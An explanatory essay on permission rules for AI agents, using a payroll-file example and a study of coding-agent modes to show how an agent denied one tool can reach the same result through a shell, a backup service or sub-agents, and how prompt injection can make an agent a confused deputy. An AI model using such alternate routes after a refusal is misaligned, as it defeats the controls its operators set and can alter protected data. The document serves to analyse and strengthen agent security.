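# Access controls that AI agents can route around: whether they give real security, and why complexity makes bypasses hard to prevent

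## Access controls, AI agents and the two positions

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which resources, and how. Its basic ideas date from the 1960s and early 1970s, when manufacturers began to sell computers that many people could use at once. Among the newest users of such systems are AI agents, which are language models that act on computer systems by calling tools in a loop to complete a task. A tool is a function such as a file editor, a command shell (a program that runs typed instructions) or a mail connector.

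Companies that deploy AI agents usually forbid them from doing certain things. Sometimes a company forbids an agent from using one tool but lets it use another that can produce the same result. One view is that such a prohibition gives no real security. The other is that every modern system that relies on layers of protection has gaps somewhere, and a gap does not make a control worthless.

### Subjects, objects, policies and mechanisms

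A subject is a person, or a program running on a person's behalf, that asks for access. An object is what the subject wants to use, such as a file, a printer or a database table. A policy sets which subjects may do what to which objects, and a mechanism is the hardware or software that enforces the policy, though it may enforce only part of it. For example, "Only the payroll clerk may change the salary file" is a policy. The mechanism is the operating-system code that checks whether a running program's account is on a list attached to the file, and refuses the write if it isn't.

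In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. They define a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. They picture each protected object behind a wall with a door, where a guard admits only those who can show that they are on his list. This protection depends on the wall having no other door.

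In one of their examples, an airline lets reservation agents make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, while boarding agents can also print the whole passenger list. The airline doesn't let reservation agents print the list so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The airline cares about where the list ends up, and the print function is only the obvious way to get it.

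### How an agent acts

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs the loop, passes the model's requests to the tools and applies the permission rules. The smallest harness in the study has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command shell. Claude Code, a commercial product, has 43 tools.

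In each turn of the loop, the model receives the conversation so far and descriptions of the tools. It responds with a request containing a tool's name and arguments, for example the editor, the location of a file and the new text. The harness checks the request against its rules, then refuses it, asks a human, or runs the tool. It returns the result to the model as further text, and the model makes its next request. The University of Vermont's help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says that the model never touches the machine directly and can only request a tool that does.

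The check can have several stages. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents a fixed order in which each stage can settle a request or pass it on. Hooks, small programs that an operator installs, run first and can refuse a call outright. The harness then checks the written rules, looking first for one that denies the call, then for one that sends it to a human, then for one that allows it. The first match decides, so a broad denial overrides a narrow permission.

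A tool runs with the rights of some account, often the user's own. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi, one of the eleven systems, runs its built-in tools with all the permissions of the person who started it. A connector to a remote service may have different rights, because it logs in with a password or token for that service. A single action can therefore go through two checks. The harness compares the tool's name and arguments with a list of rules, while the operating system or remote service checks whether the account has permission for the action.

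In Claude Code, a user who refuses a request from the model can add a reason, which the harness forwards to the model. The model then continues the task and may try another way to finish it. This is useful when the first attempt failed because of a mistyped file name, but troublesome when the user meant the refusal as a prohibition.

### The payroll file

Suppose a company gives an office agent a file editor, a command shell and access to the backup service so that it can sort documents, update spreadsheets and retrieve old versions of overwritten files. One file in the agent's folder lists staff salaries, and the agent must not change it. The administrator adds a rule to the harness that stops the agent from using the editor on that file. No rule covers the shell, which runs under an office manager's account that can write to the folder, or the backup service, which can replace any file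 with an earlier copy.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) define an outcome by its target, the conditions under which it counts and a criterion for when it has occurred. In their banking example, requesting and approving a payment only contribute to the outcome, which occurs when the money reaches the client's account. For the payroll file, the outcome occurs when the file holds salaries other than those the payroll department last entered, whichever program put them there. Restoring last month's copy would count, even though nobody typed in a salary.

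A route is a sequence of interfaces through which the agent can reach an outcome, and a bypass is a route that the control does not check and that leads to a forbidden outcome. The administrator's rule is a partial control because it checks the editor but not the shell or the backup service.

The agent could alter the file without anyone intending harm. The office manager may ask it to replace the company's old name in every document in the folder, and the model may include the payroll file by mistake. When the edit is refused, the model may treat the refusal as a technical fault and use the shell instead. An attacker could also cause the change through what security researchers call prompt injection, in which the model follows text in an outside document that looks like an instruction.

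### In the prompt, in the harness, or underneath

The administrator's simplest alternative was to tell the agent in the prompt not to change the payroll file. The advantage of this instruction over the harness rule is that it names the outcome, so it applies to all three tools. But nothing enforces it except the model's tendency to comply. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

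A rule in the harness is code, so it holds however badly the model misreads its task, and text in a document can't change it. But it covers little. The University of Texas at Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides, states that such rules "govern tool calls, not the processes they start". Once a shell has started another program, the harness doesn't control what that program opens. Anthropic says that a rule denying a particular command covers the form in which the model usually writes the command, and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A security boundary is a separation that the maker promises will hold and treats as broken if someone crosses it. An operator can also deny a whole tool, in which case Claude Code removes it from what the model sees and leaves the other tools in place.

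The third place is underneath the agent, in the operating system or the remote service. In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can reach, whatever program it is running. OpenAI says the sandbox of its coding agent Codex covers the commands the agent starts as well as its built-in file operations. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. These limits can be partial too. The University of Vermont warns its users that the sandbox in Claude Code applies to shell commands but not to the built-in tool for reading files. It calls the belief that the sandbox restricts all reading the most common mistake.

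The bank in Chen and colleagues illustrates access control for a remote service. In one arrangement, the case handler has no access to payments, and the system cannot compensate a client at all. In another, the handler can pay clients alone. In the third, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one, so compensation takes both of them. The three arrangements differ in who holds payment access at the bank. Removing a button from the handler's screen would not prevent payments if the same login still worked elsewhere.

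### The reference monitor and three design principles

The classic account of what a dependable check requires comes from Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Anderson distinguished the outside attacker, against whom he thought existing defences were largely adequate, from the malicious user who already has access and can write programs. An AI agent with a shell is in the second position, whatever its intentions, because it already has an account and can run code.

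Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs. It confirms that the reference is authorized and of the right kind, since a program allowed to read a file may not be allowed to write to it. He set three requirements for the monitor.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If the office agent can rewrite the list of rules that binds it, the list guarantees nothing.

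The system must always invoke the access check, for every program and for the operating system. This is the requirement the payroll rule most clearly fails, because the check runs when the model calls the editor but not when the shell writes to the same file.

It must also be small enough for analysis and tests to show that it is correct. Anderson estimated that the operating systems of his day had 100,000 instructions or more and thought it virtually impossible to validate them, so he wanted to put the security-critical part in a small, separate kernel. A reviewer can read a few pages of checking code in an afternoon, but cannot confirm that a check is correct if its result depends on everything else on the machine.

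Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, three of which bear directly on agents. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check of authority at every access to every object, explicitly including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Restoring a file from backup is recovery, so by this principle the backup service needs the same check on the payroll file as the editor does.

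Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. The argument for it is that people doing their normal work do not try improper paths, so they don't notice a mistake that opens one. Someone has to find it by reading the design line by line. A reviewer can quickly understand a rule that only the payroll department's account may write to the salary file. A list of forbidden editors, commands and services takes much longer to review, and someone has to extend it whenever the agent gains a tool.

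Under least privilege, every program and user has only the rights its job requires. An agent that answers questions about annual leave needs to read the leave calendar, but it doesn't need to write to the salary folder. Without that write access, the agent can't change salaries by mistake, and an auditor checking which programs could have altered them has one fewer to examine.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules. They saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble, and thought designers should then make sure that they have accounted for the trouble or that it is unimportant. Both positions on the payroll rule can start from this view.

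### The two positions

Those who hold that the rule gives no real security argue from the outcome. The company wants its salary figures left alone, whichever program might alter them. An agent denied the editor can still alter them by itself, using tools and rights it already has. Chen and colleagues write that one coding agent's restriction on built-in editing changes how the agent modifies a file, but not whether it can. The bypass also takes little effort. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the "work factor", which compares the effort of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. An agent already has descriptions of its other tools, so a denied request may set it back by only a single call. They also reserved the word "protection" for mechanisms that withstand deliberate acts. They judged that a device against mistakes has little value as protection if a user can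 deliberately bypass it, however useful it is otherwise.

Some people make the harsher argument that the rule does damage, because an administrator who believes the payroll file is safe may give the agent wider access than before. Barbaste and colleagues report that Pi's documentation rejects a partial sandbox inside the program for this reason, since it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Anderson wrote that solving the procedural problems of handling classified data, without solving the problem of malicious users, would bring only an "illusion of security" and a real danger of compromise. People who take this view still usually accept access control in the form of a limit on the agent's account, because it applies to both the editor and the shell, provided that the backup service has its own limit.

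The opposing position starts from the observation that every system has flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged this in 1975 and offered their principles as a way to reduce the number and seriousness of those flaws. If a single gap made a control worthless, the operating system's own checks would be worthless once someone found a bug in them, and so would the account limit that the other side prefers. Every control would fail that standard, so it can't help an administrator choose between them. The administrator needs to know how often the payroll file would change with and without the rule, and what drawbacks the rule has.

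By that measure, the rule may help a fair amount. It stops an agent that includes the file by mistake and, once refused, skips it or asks the office manager. The refusal can also reveal a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the file changes anyway, an accident is a less likely explanation. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point about systems that only have safeguards against mistakes, though they added that it would be wrong to claim such systems provide any security. Even Anderson accepted that limiting what a user can do on a machine reduces the threat, though it does not eliminate it. Anthropic recommends combining permission rules with sandboxing as defence in depth, which means using several controls so that one failure does not by itself cause a breach.

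The two positions disagree partly about the word "security", which can mean a guarantee against a determined party or simply fewer bad results. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, so evidence can bear on it. The first position is stronger if agents under such a restriction can bring about the same outcomes as agents without it, and stronger still if they do so in ordinary work with no attacker present. Chen and colleagues supply a test for whether they can. A control changes authority, meaning what the participants can bring about, only if it removes routes to the outcome or requires more participants on the routes that remain. Their measure deliberately leaves out frequency, so it can establish that an agent can reach the payroll file, but not how often it would. The first position would be weaker if payroll files changed much less often under the rule even though the shell had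 been available all along, or if administrators who write partial rules turned out to keep up their other precautions.

The best evidence for the second position would be a lower rate of altered files, along with signs that the remaining routes take more effort or leave traces that someone reads in time. Evidence against that position would be that agents nearly always switch to another tool when refused, or that one open route, such as the shell, bypasses several layers at once. If the administrator could limit the agent's account and its backup credentials in the same ten minutes he spent on the editor rule, there would be little reason to use the rule alone, even if it prevented some mistakes.

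## Why blocking one route does not block the result

The case against the payroll rule rests on a short argument:

1. The company's policy forbids an outcome. The file must not hold salaries other than those the payroll department last entered.
2. The rule in the harness checks an action, namely the use of the editor on that file.
3. The agent may take another action, such as writing to the file from the shell, that produces the same outcome.
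4. The rule therefore does not enforce the policy.

The conclusion follows if "enforce" means that the outcome cannot occur while the rule is working. The rule can still have an effect, since the agent might never use the shell on the file. People who accept the argument can therefore disagree about whether the rule is worth having.

### When the argument applies

Some policies that seem to be about actions can be restated as bans on outcomes. For example, a company may require staff to change salaries only through a payroll form, because the form records who made each change. An office manager who types the correct salary straight into the file breaks this policy. The company could restate it as a ban on any salary in the file without a matching entry in the form's records. The editor rule does worse under the restated policy than before, because even a correct figure written from the shell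 now counts as a breach. Denying the editor is fully effective when the policy really is about an action, such as when the company pays for each use of the editor and wants the agent to stop adding to the bill.

The harness rule checks an action, but not every control does. Chen and colleagues distinguish request mediation, in which a mechanism inspects a single request and admits or refuses it, from a resource boundary, which limits what any admitted program can reach. The editor rule is request mediation, while a limit on the files that the agent's account may write to is a resource boundary. If such a limit protected the payroll file, the argument would apply only to the backup service, which has its own rights.

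Whether the agent can get the same result through another permitted action depends on the system. If the editor were the agent's only means of writing, the rule would fully enforce the policy. But suppose the agent also has an unrestricted shell that runs under the same account as the editor. If that account can write to the payroll file, the agent can use the shell to change salaries despite the rule. If it can't, the rule is unnecessary, because the editor couldn't have changed the file anyway.

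*Metis* (Yu, 2026), which describes a program for running agents, draws a similar lesson from a study of Claude Code's permission checks. Tools with equivalent effects may face different checks, so Yu argues that a permission gate must report which paths to an effect it covers. The study also found that an agent could complete its task while some of its actions crossed the boundary its user had intended. An administrator who checks only that the agent has put the company's new name in the documents would miss such actions.

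### Permission and authority

Researchers who study capability systems use the terms "permission" and "authority" to describe the gap between the rule and the policy. In a capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, called a capability. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, define a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly, and its authority as the effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs it is allowed to interact with. They adapted this from Bishop and Snyder's distinction between transfers of information by right and transfers in fact.

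*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may write to the system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission, though nobody has broken a rule or exploited a bug. His authority depends partly on how permissions are arranged and partly on how Alice behaves. If Alice started refusing his requests, he would lose that authority even though every permission stayed the same.

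In an online discussion, Karp (2026) used an example to distinguish permission from authority. If you have permission to invoke a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make that update. The office agent has this kind of authority over the payroll file because it may ask the backup service for a restoration, and the service may write to any file.

The shell is a slightly different case because whether the agent has permission depends on which system one checks. Miller and Shapiro write, "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." The harness does not permit the agent to edit the payroll file, but the operating system checks only the account the agent uses, and that account has permission to write to the file. Audits of the two systems would therefore give opposite answers about permission, and both would be correct.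 The company wants to know whether the agent can change anyone's salary, which is a question about authority, and the answer does not depend on which system is audited.

Authority is much harder to calculate than permission. Miller compares several analyses an administrator might use to decide whether an arrangement is acceptable. Checking current permissions is trivial, but he classes it as unsafe because it doesn't reveal indirect access. The administrator needs to know what authority a program will eventually have, but that depends on the behaviour of every program along the way, and Miller classes calculating it as intractable.

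Miller's solution is to calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the real eventual authority (EA). If the administrator assumes that every program will do whatever its permissions allow, including passing on any request, the arrangement, or topology, of permissions alone gives an upper bound (TA). Taking account of how some trusted programs behave gives a tighter bound (BA). Miller writes the relationship as EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. If "the agent can change the payroll file" is missing from either bound, it must also be missing from EA.

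The topology bound can include routes that the behaviour bound leaves out. Suppose the backup service always refuses to restore the payroll file for the agent. The topology bound still includes a route through the service, because the agent can send requests to the service and the service can write to the file. The behaviour bound leaves this route out, provided the administrator has correctly understood how the service works. Relying on the topology bound therefore means rejecting some acceptable arrangements, while relying on the behaviour bound requires knowledge of the programs involved. Miller defined these bounds informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions using a small object-oriented language.

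Miller and Shapiro think it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege meant least permission or least authority, and they call the difference enormous. The payroll administrator removed a permission by denying the agent the editor, but the agent keeps the same authority over salaries as long as the shell can write to the file.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix programs that can both copy a file. One receives the names of the source and destination as text, and because the user might name any file, it needs access to all of the user's files. The other receives two files that the shell has already opened, and needs no other access. On ordinary systems the second program also runs with all the user's rights, but it could work without them. How much authority a tool needs therefore depends partly on whether its user gives it the resource itself or a name to look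 up.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

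The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and the user was running the compiler. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it has authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The compiler should have used its licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which to apply. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) stress that the compiler used access it was supposed to have, but for the wrong purpose.

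Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but that directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in it. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only that file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the programmers might have to change the compiler whenever someone added another.

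The payroll administrator would have the same difficulty listing every tool that could change the file, and even a complete list may become outdated. Hardy says the compiler's code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence for the statistics file. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

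Tymshare modified the system so that a program could choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler tried to open the billing file on the user's authority, the request would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a reference that both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it. A user who has no access to the billing records has no such reference to give.

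Miller and colleagues call authority that a program exercises without selecting it "ambient authority". They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone entitled to enter, so nobody has to choose a key. Programs that must choose which authority to use can avoid confusion, but one that tries all its keys until one works can still open the wrong door on someone else's behalf. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different, and define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

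The backup service in the office could be a confused deputy. It needs rights over every file because it may have to restore any of them. If it checks only its own rights when the agent asks for the payroll file, it will restore the file regardless of the limits on the agent.

The agent can also be a confused deputy. A supplier has no rights in the company's systems, but the agent that reads its invoice runs with the office manager's rights. If a prompt injection in the invoice succeeds, the supplier can in effect use those rights. Chen and colleagues also class bypasses of the checks on an agent's commands as confused deputy problems. The editor rule helps in these situations only if the agent uses the editor.

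### Routes as a graph

In a graph of the payroll system, the points are the agent, the editor, the shell, the backup service and the altered payroll file. An arrow runs from one point to another when the first can cause the second to act or change, and each path from the agent to the altered file is a route. A control removes some of the arrows, and it prevents the outcome exactly when no route remains. The removed arrows then form what mathematicians call a cut. Chen and colleagues state the same condition for their measure of authority, in which making an outcome unavailable means eliminating every successful route to it.

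The drawing also shows why counting the agent's tools can be misleading. If the shell can also contact the backup service, taking away the agent's backup tool removes one arrow but leaves the longer path from the agent through the shell and the service to the file. The administrator has to look for paths, which may combine several tools. He may also be able to cut every path at the file, where they all end.

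Miller bases his topology bound on how references spread in an object-capability system. One program can affect another only by using a reference to it. A program can create new objects and give them references it already has, but it can get a reference to an existing object only from something that already holds one. Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two parts of the reference graph are not connected, nothing in either part can connect them. Miller and colleagues use this result to show that capability systems can confine a program, which some earlier researchers had denied. It is enough to check that the program's part of the graph has no connection to the rest.

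This helps a cut last, but it takes more work to achieve on an ordinary office computer, where a program can try any file name and the account's rights decide whether the attempt succeeds. Miller's analysis also covers only overt interactions that follow the system's rules, not covert channels, through which programs influence each other by means that nobody intended for communication. A person outside the system can always add an arrow, for instance by giving the agent a new tool.

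Some controls leave a route open but require another person's approval. To deal with these, Chen and colleagues look at each group of participants that can bring about an outcome and from which no member can be removed. They call such a group a minimal sufficient coalition. The number of participants an outcome requires is the size of the smallest such group:

m(x) = min |S|

Here x is the outcome, S is any of the minimal sufficient coalitions for x, and |S| is the number of members in S.

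Suppose the administrator lets the agent edit the payroll file in the editor if the office manager approves. The editor route now needs both the agent and the manager, but the shell route still needs only the agent, so m(x) is still 1, however carefully the manager reads each request. To raise it to 2, the administrator would have to remove or add an approval to every route that a participant can complete alone.

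Chen and colleagues add that lowering one participant's authority takes less than this. The administrator can restrict the office agent while still letting the payroll clerk, whose job is to change salaries, do so without anyone's help. But if the company has a second agent that can write to the file and does whatever the office agent asks, the office agent regains its authority through that agent, as Bob did through Alice.

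### What each route costs

Some routes also take more effort than others. In an invented example, changing the payroll file takes the agent 1 unit of effort through the editor, 2 through the shell and 5 through the backup service, where it first has to find a suitable old copy. If a rule covering a tool closes every route that uses it, the agent needs only the effort of the easiest route still open.

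| Tools the rule covers | Cheapest route left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Editor | 1 |
| Editor | Shell | 2 |
| Editor and shell | Backup service | 5 |
| Editor, shell and backup service | None | No route |

Denying the editor raises the minimum from 1 to 2, and denying the shell as well raises it to 5. The agent can still reach the file unless a rule covers all three tools.

The benefit of covering a tool depends on what else the rule covers. If the administrator covers the backup service and then the shell, the minimum stays at 1 after each step. Of the eight possible combinations of the three tools, the four that omit the editor leave the easiest route unchanged. An administrator could spend weeks securing the backup service and the shell without making it any harder for the agent to change a salary.

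The table can also be wrong if the list of routes is incomplete. Suppose the list omits a file-synchronization program on the same computer that can overwrite the payroll file at a cost of 3. The rule that covers the editor and the shell then leaves a minimum cost of 3, where the administrator expected 5. Extending the rule to the backup service still leaves a minimum of 3, where he expected no route at all. His estimate for the editor rule alone would still be correct, because the shell has a lower cost than the omitted program.

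These numbers measure effort and don't predict how often the agent will take each route. A language model doesn't necessarily look for the easiest one. The office agent's ordinary work includes retrieving old versions of files, so an employee might ask it to return the whole folder to last month's state. The agent would then change the payroll file by the route that takes the most effort in the table, without having tried the editor. For someone who wants to alter a salary on purpose, a rise in effort from 1 to 5 may matter more, though how much depends on that person's time and resources.

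### Rules against slips and rules for workflow

The administrator might object that he meant the editor rule only to prevent slips, such as the agent including the payroll file when it replaces the company's old name, and not to stop a determined agent. Or he might have wanted to shape the workflow. Some coding agents, for example, have a planning mode that restricts the editor. The restriction can encourage the agent to finish a plan before changing files, even if the agent could still change them through the shell.

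Security researchers have long recognized rules of this kind. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object. It is meant to discourage abuse by giving people a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A hospital might ask doctors to type a reason before they open the record of a patient who isn't theirs. Any doctor can type a false reason, but many who are merely curious will decide not to open the record.

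If the administrator only wanted fewer slips, or a plan before any changes, the argument at the start doesn't apply to his rule, because its first premise, that he meant to rule out an outcome, is false. We should judge the rule by whether it achieves his purpose. An open shell is a problem for it only to the extent that the agent responds to refusals by using the shell.

Catching slips is a fair reason to keep the rule, but the company should not then list it as a protection against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. It would be false to say "the agent cannot change the payroll file" as long as the agent can do so through the shell or the backup service. An accurate description is "the agent's editor will not open the payroll file", which is also more likely to prompt a colleague to ask about the other tools.

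Yu offers a useful model for such descriptions. In a test of Metis, the permission gate made the expected decision in all ten declared cases, which covered five ways of invoking a tool. Yu still lists, for each boundary in the system, the program's assumptions and what the evidence does not establish. For example, Metis relies on each tool to declare the permissions it needs correctly, and Yu does not claim that tools have no hidden side effects. The payroll administrator could write a similar note explaining that the editor rule depends on changes going through the editor, and that it does not establish that salaries stay the same when the agent uses the shell or the backup service. A colleague considering whether to let the agent read mail from outside the company would then know not to count on the rule to protect the salaries.

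## What coding agents can still do under their restrictions

Coding agents have settings that restrict them much as the editor rule restricts the office agent. For example, a planning mode may deny the agent its file editor, and an approval mode may make it ask before running certain commands. Chen and colleagues measured what OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode can still do under such settings.

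Barbaste and colleagues compared 13 configurations, each a product with one fixed group of settings. Codex has three. In Ask, the user approves certain actions, in Auto a second model called Guardian approves them, and in Full Access nobody does. OpenCode has two, Build for ordinary work and Plan for planning. Gemini CLI has eight, because each of its four modes can run with or without Model Review, in which another model checks the agent's requests. The researchers report that Gemini's Default mode asks the user about each tool call, Auto-edit approves edits by itself but still asks about shell commands, and Plan allows only reading. The fourth mode, Yolo, rarely asks.

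### A list of 599 outcomes

To compare the configurations, Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. They call this list a portfolio. The largest group, with 146 outcomes, concerns files and their content. Other groups include software development and delivery (99), business applications and records (62), and identity and access (57).

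A deployment counts only when the running application changes, so updating the stored code is not enough. To replace a credential, the agent must activate the new one and retire the old one. For each outcome, the researchers kept conditions the same across every configuration, including the account's rights, the installed programs and any existing credentials, so a difference in the results can't come from an account with more access.

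They first read the source code of one version of each product to see who could act, who could approve and what limits applied. They then carried out the operations in simulated environments, with synthetic data and credentials, and checked whether each outcome had occurred. They compared the available routes to find the smallest group of participants that could produce each outcome. This gave 7,787 results across 13 configurations. They supplied the approvals themselves because they wanted to know what becomes possible when a reviewer agrees, not how often reviewers agree.

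### Reach and participation

The results again use m(x), the number of participants in the smallest coalition sufficient for outcome x. If no coalition is sufficient, x cannot be reached.

System Authority, written v, is the share of the list that a configuration can bring about at all. Authority Separation, written m̄, is the average of m(x) over the outcomes within reach:

v = |X_C| / |X*|

m̄ = Σ m(x) / |X_C|

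Here X* is the whole list, X_C is the set of outcomes within reach of configuration C, and the sum runs over X_C.

Under Ask, the Codex assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. Two are out of reach, a password change and the activation of a group membership. System Authority is therefore 597/599, or 0.997. Authority Separation is:

m̄ = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 876 / 597 = 1.467

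A value of 1 would mean that every reachable outcome needs only one participant, and a value of 2 would mean that reachable outcomes need two on average. The table gives the results for all 13 configurations, including how many outcomes need one, two or three participants.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Out of reach | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
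| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default + Model Review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + Model Review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
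| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo + Model Review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan + Model Review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

Authority Separation can mislead on its own. Without Model Review, Gemini's Yolo and Plan modes each require user approval for seven outcomes, but Plan's value is higher (1.092 against 1.013). Plan can reach only 76 outcomes, so the seven that need approval count for more in the average.

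### Denying the editor or removing the shell

In its documentation, OpenCode explains that Plan mode denies file edits except to OpenCode's own plan files, and adds, "Shell commands are not generally denied." An agent in Plan can therefore use the shell to make changes it can't make in the editor. It can also hand work to other agents that have the same shell. Chen and colleagues found that Plan and Build can bring about exactly the same 537 outcomes, and that each outcome takes only one participant.

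A user who chooses Plan mode to prevent the agent from changing anything is therefore mistaken, though the mode may still encourage the agent to plan first.

OpenCode's security policy, *Security*, describes the permission system as a way to keep users aware of what the agent is doing, not as security isolation. OpenCode's *Agents* shows how to make a restriction broader, with an example of a read-only reviewer that is denied both the editor and the shell. An older copy of OpenCode's documentation describes a version of Plan that disabled the shell by default, along with the tools for writing and editing. The result for Plan is therefore specific to the version that the researchers tested, and an administrator who remembers the older behaviour could easily overestimate what the newer version blocks.

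Gemini's Plan has the same name but a very different effect. It removes the shell, which reduces the number of outcomes within reach from 552 to 76, a drop of 86 per cent. A shell gives an agent access to programming languages, databases, network programs and services to which the user has already logged in. Chen and colleagues found that a few such general tools account for much of the list in all three products. In the graph of routes, most paths to the outcomes run through the shell, so removing it cuts all of those paths.

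An agent with only a shell may be able to do more than one with twenty specialized tools. But a coding agent often needs the shell for legitimate work, such as running a program's tests. Removing it may be acceptable while the agent is planning, but not when it has to finish the job.

Gemini's Plan mode also keeps its built-in tools for reading and searching. It would be a reasonable choice for a company that wants to prevent changes to its salary figures, but it might not help one that wants to limit who sees them.

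### Requiring a second party

Codex's Full Access makes 599 outcomes possible, only two more than Ask. The larger change is that the assistant no longer needs a reviewer for the 279 outcomes that required one under Ask or Auto. This raises the share of the list that it can bring about alone from 53 to 100 per cent.

A user who switches from Ask to Full Access therefore mostly gives up the ability to refuse requests. If the user would have approved everything without reading it, the two settings lead to much the same results on those 279 outcomes. The calculation counts each reviewer as one participant, however careful that reviewer is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an Anthropic report that people accept most permission prompts.

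For the same reason, Ask and Auto have identical figures, even though a person reviews requests in Ask and a model does in Auto. That model, Guardian, can also bring about 134 of the outcomes without the assistant, including 104 that consist of reading something. Anyone who adds a reviewer with its own tools should check what those tools can do.

Model Review in Gemini CLI adds a participant to almost every route without closing any. In Default mode, 552 outcomes remain reachable, but most now require the assistant, the user and the reviewing model, which raises Authority Separation from 1.857 to 2.837. Eleven outcomes still need only one participant because they are complete before the review.

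Yolo with Model Review scores 1.993, higher than Default without it, which scores 1.857. By this measure, an agent whose requests mostly go to another model is more closely controlled than one whose requests mostly go to a person. Whether it is safer depends on which harmful requests each reviewer would refuse, and the researchers did not measure that.

Gemini's Plan lowers System Authority by closing routes, and Model Review raises Authority Separation by adding a participant. OpenCode's Plan restricts one interface and changes neither figure.

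### Additional agents

Coding agents can start other agents to share the work. To find out whether these extra agents act as a further check, Chen and colleagues calculated a third measure, Principal Authority, for each participant. For every outcome, a participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. Its Principal Authority is its average score over all 599 outcomes.

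The Codex assistant under Ask scores 1 for each of the 318 outcomes it can bring about alone and ½ for each of the 279 that also need the user:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

When the assistant starts another one, the new assistant also has a score of 0.764, and the original's score stays the same. Chen and colleagues call this replication because another participant can now do the same things. By contrast, when Gemini's Yolo runs with Model Review, which adds a required reviewer, the main assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468 because the assistant can no longer complete most outcomes by itself.

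An agent's stated purpose does not reliably predict this score. OpenCode describes its Explore agent as a read-only tool for exploring code and the web, but Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. Gemini's Investigator scores only 0.115 without Model Review because its routes are limited to reading, and Gemini's CLI Help agent scores zero. A company that starts an Explore agent to look at the payroll folder has therefore not limited what the agent can do there.

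### How firm the figures are

The percentages depend on which outcomes the researchers listed. They weighted all 599 equally as a convention for comparison and say this doesn't imply that each would do equal harm. A company worried about twelve outcomes needs the results for those twelve. Gemini's Plan would probably look much less restrictive if the list were mostly files to read.

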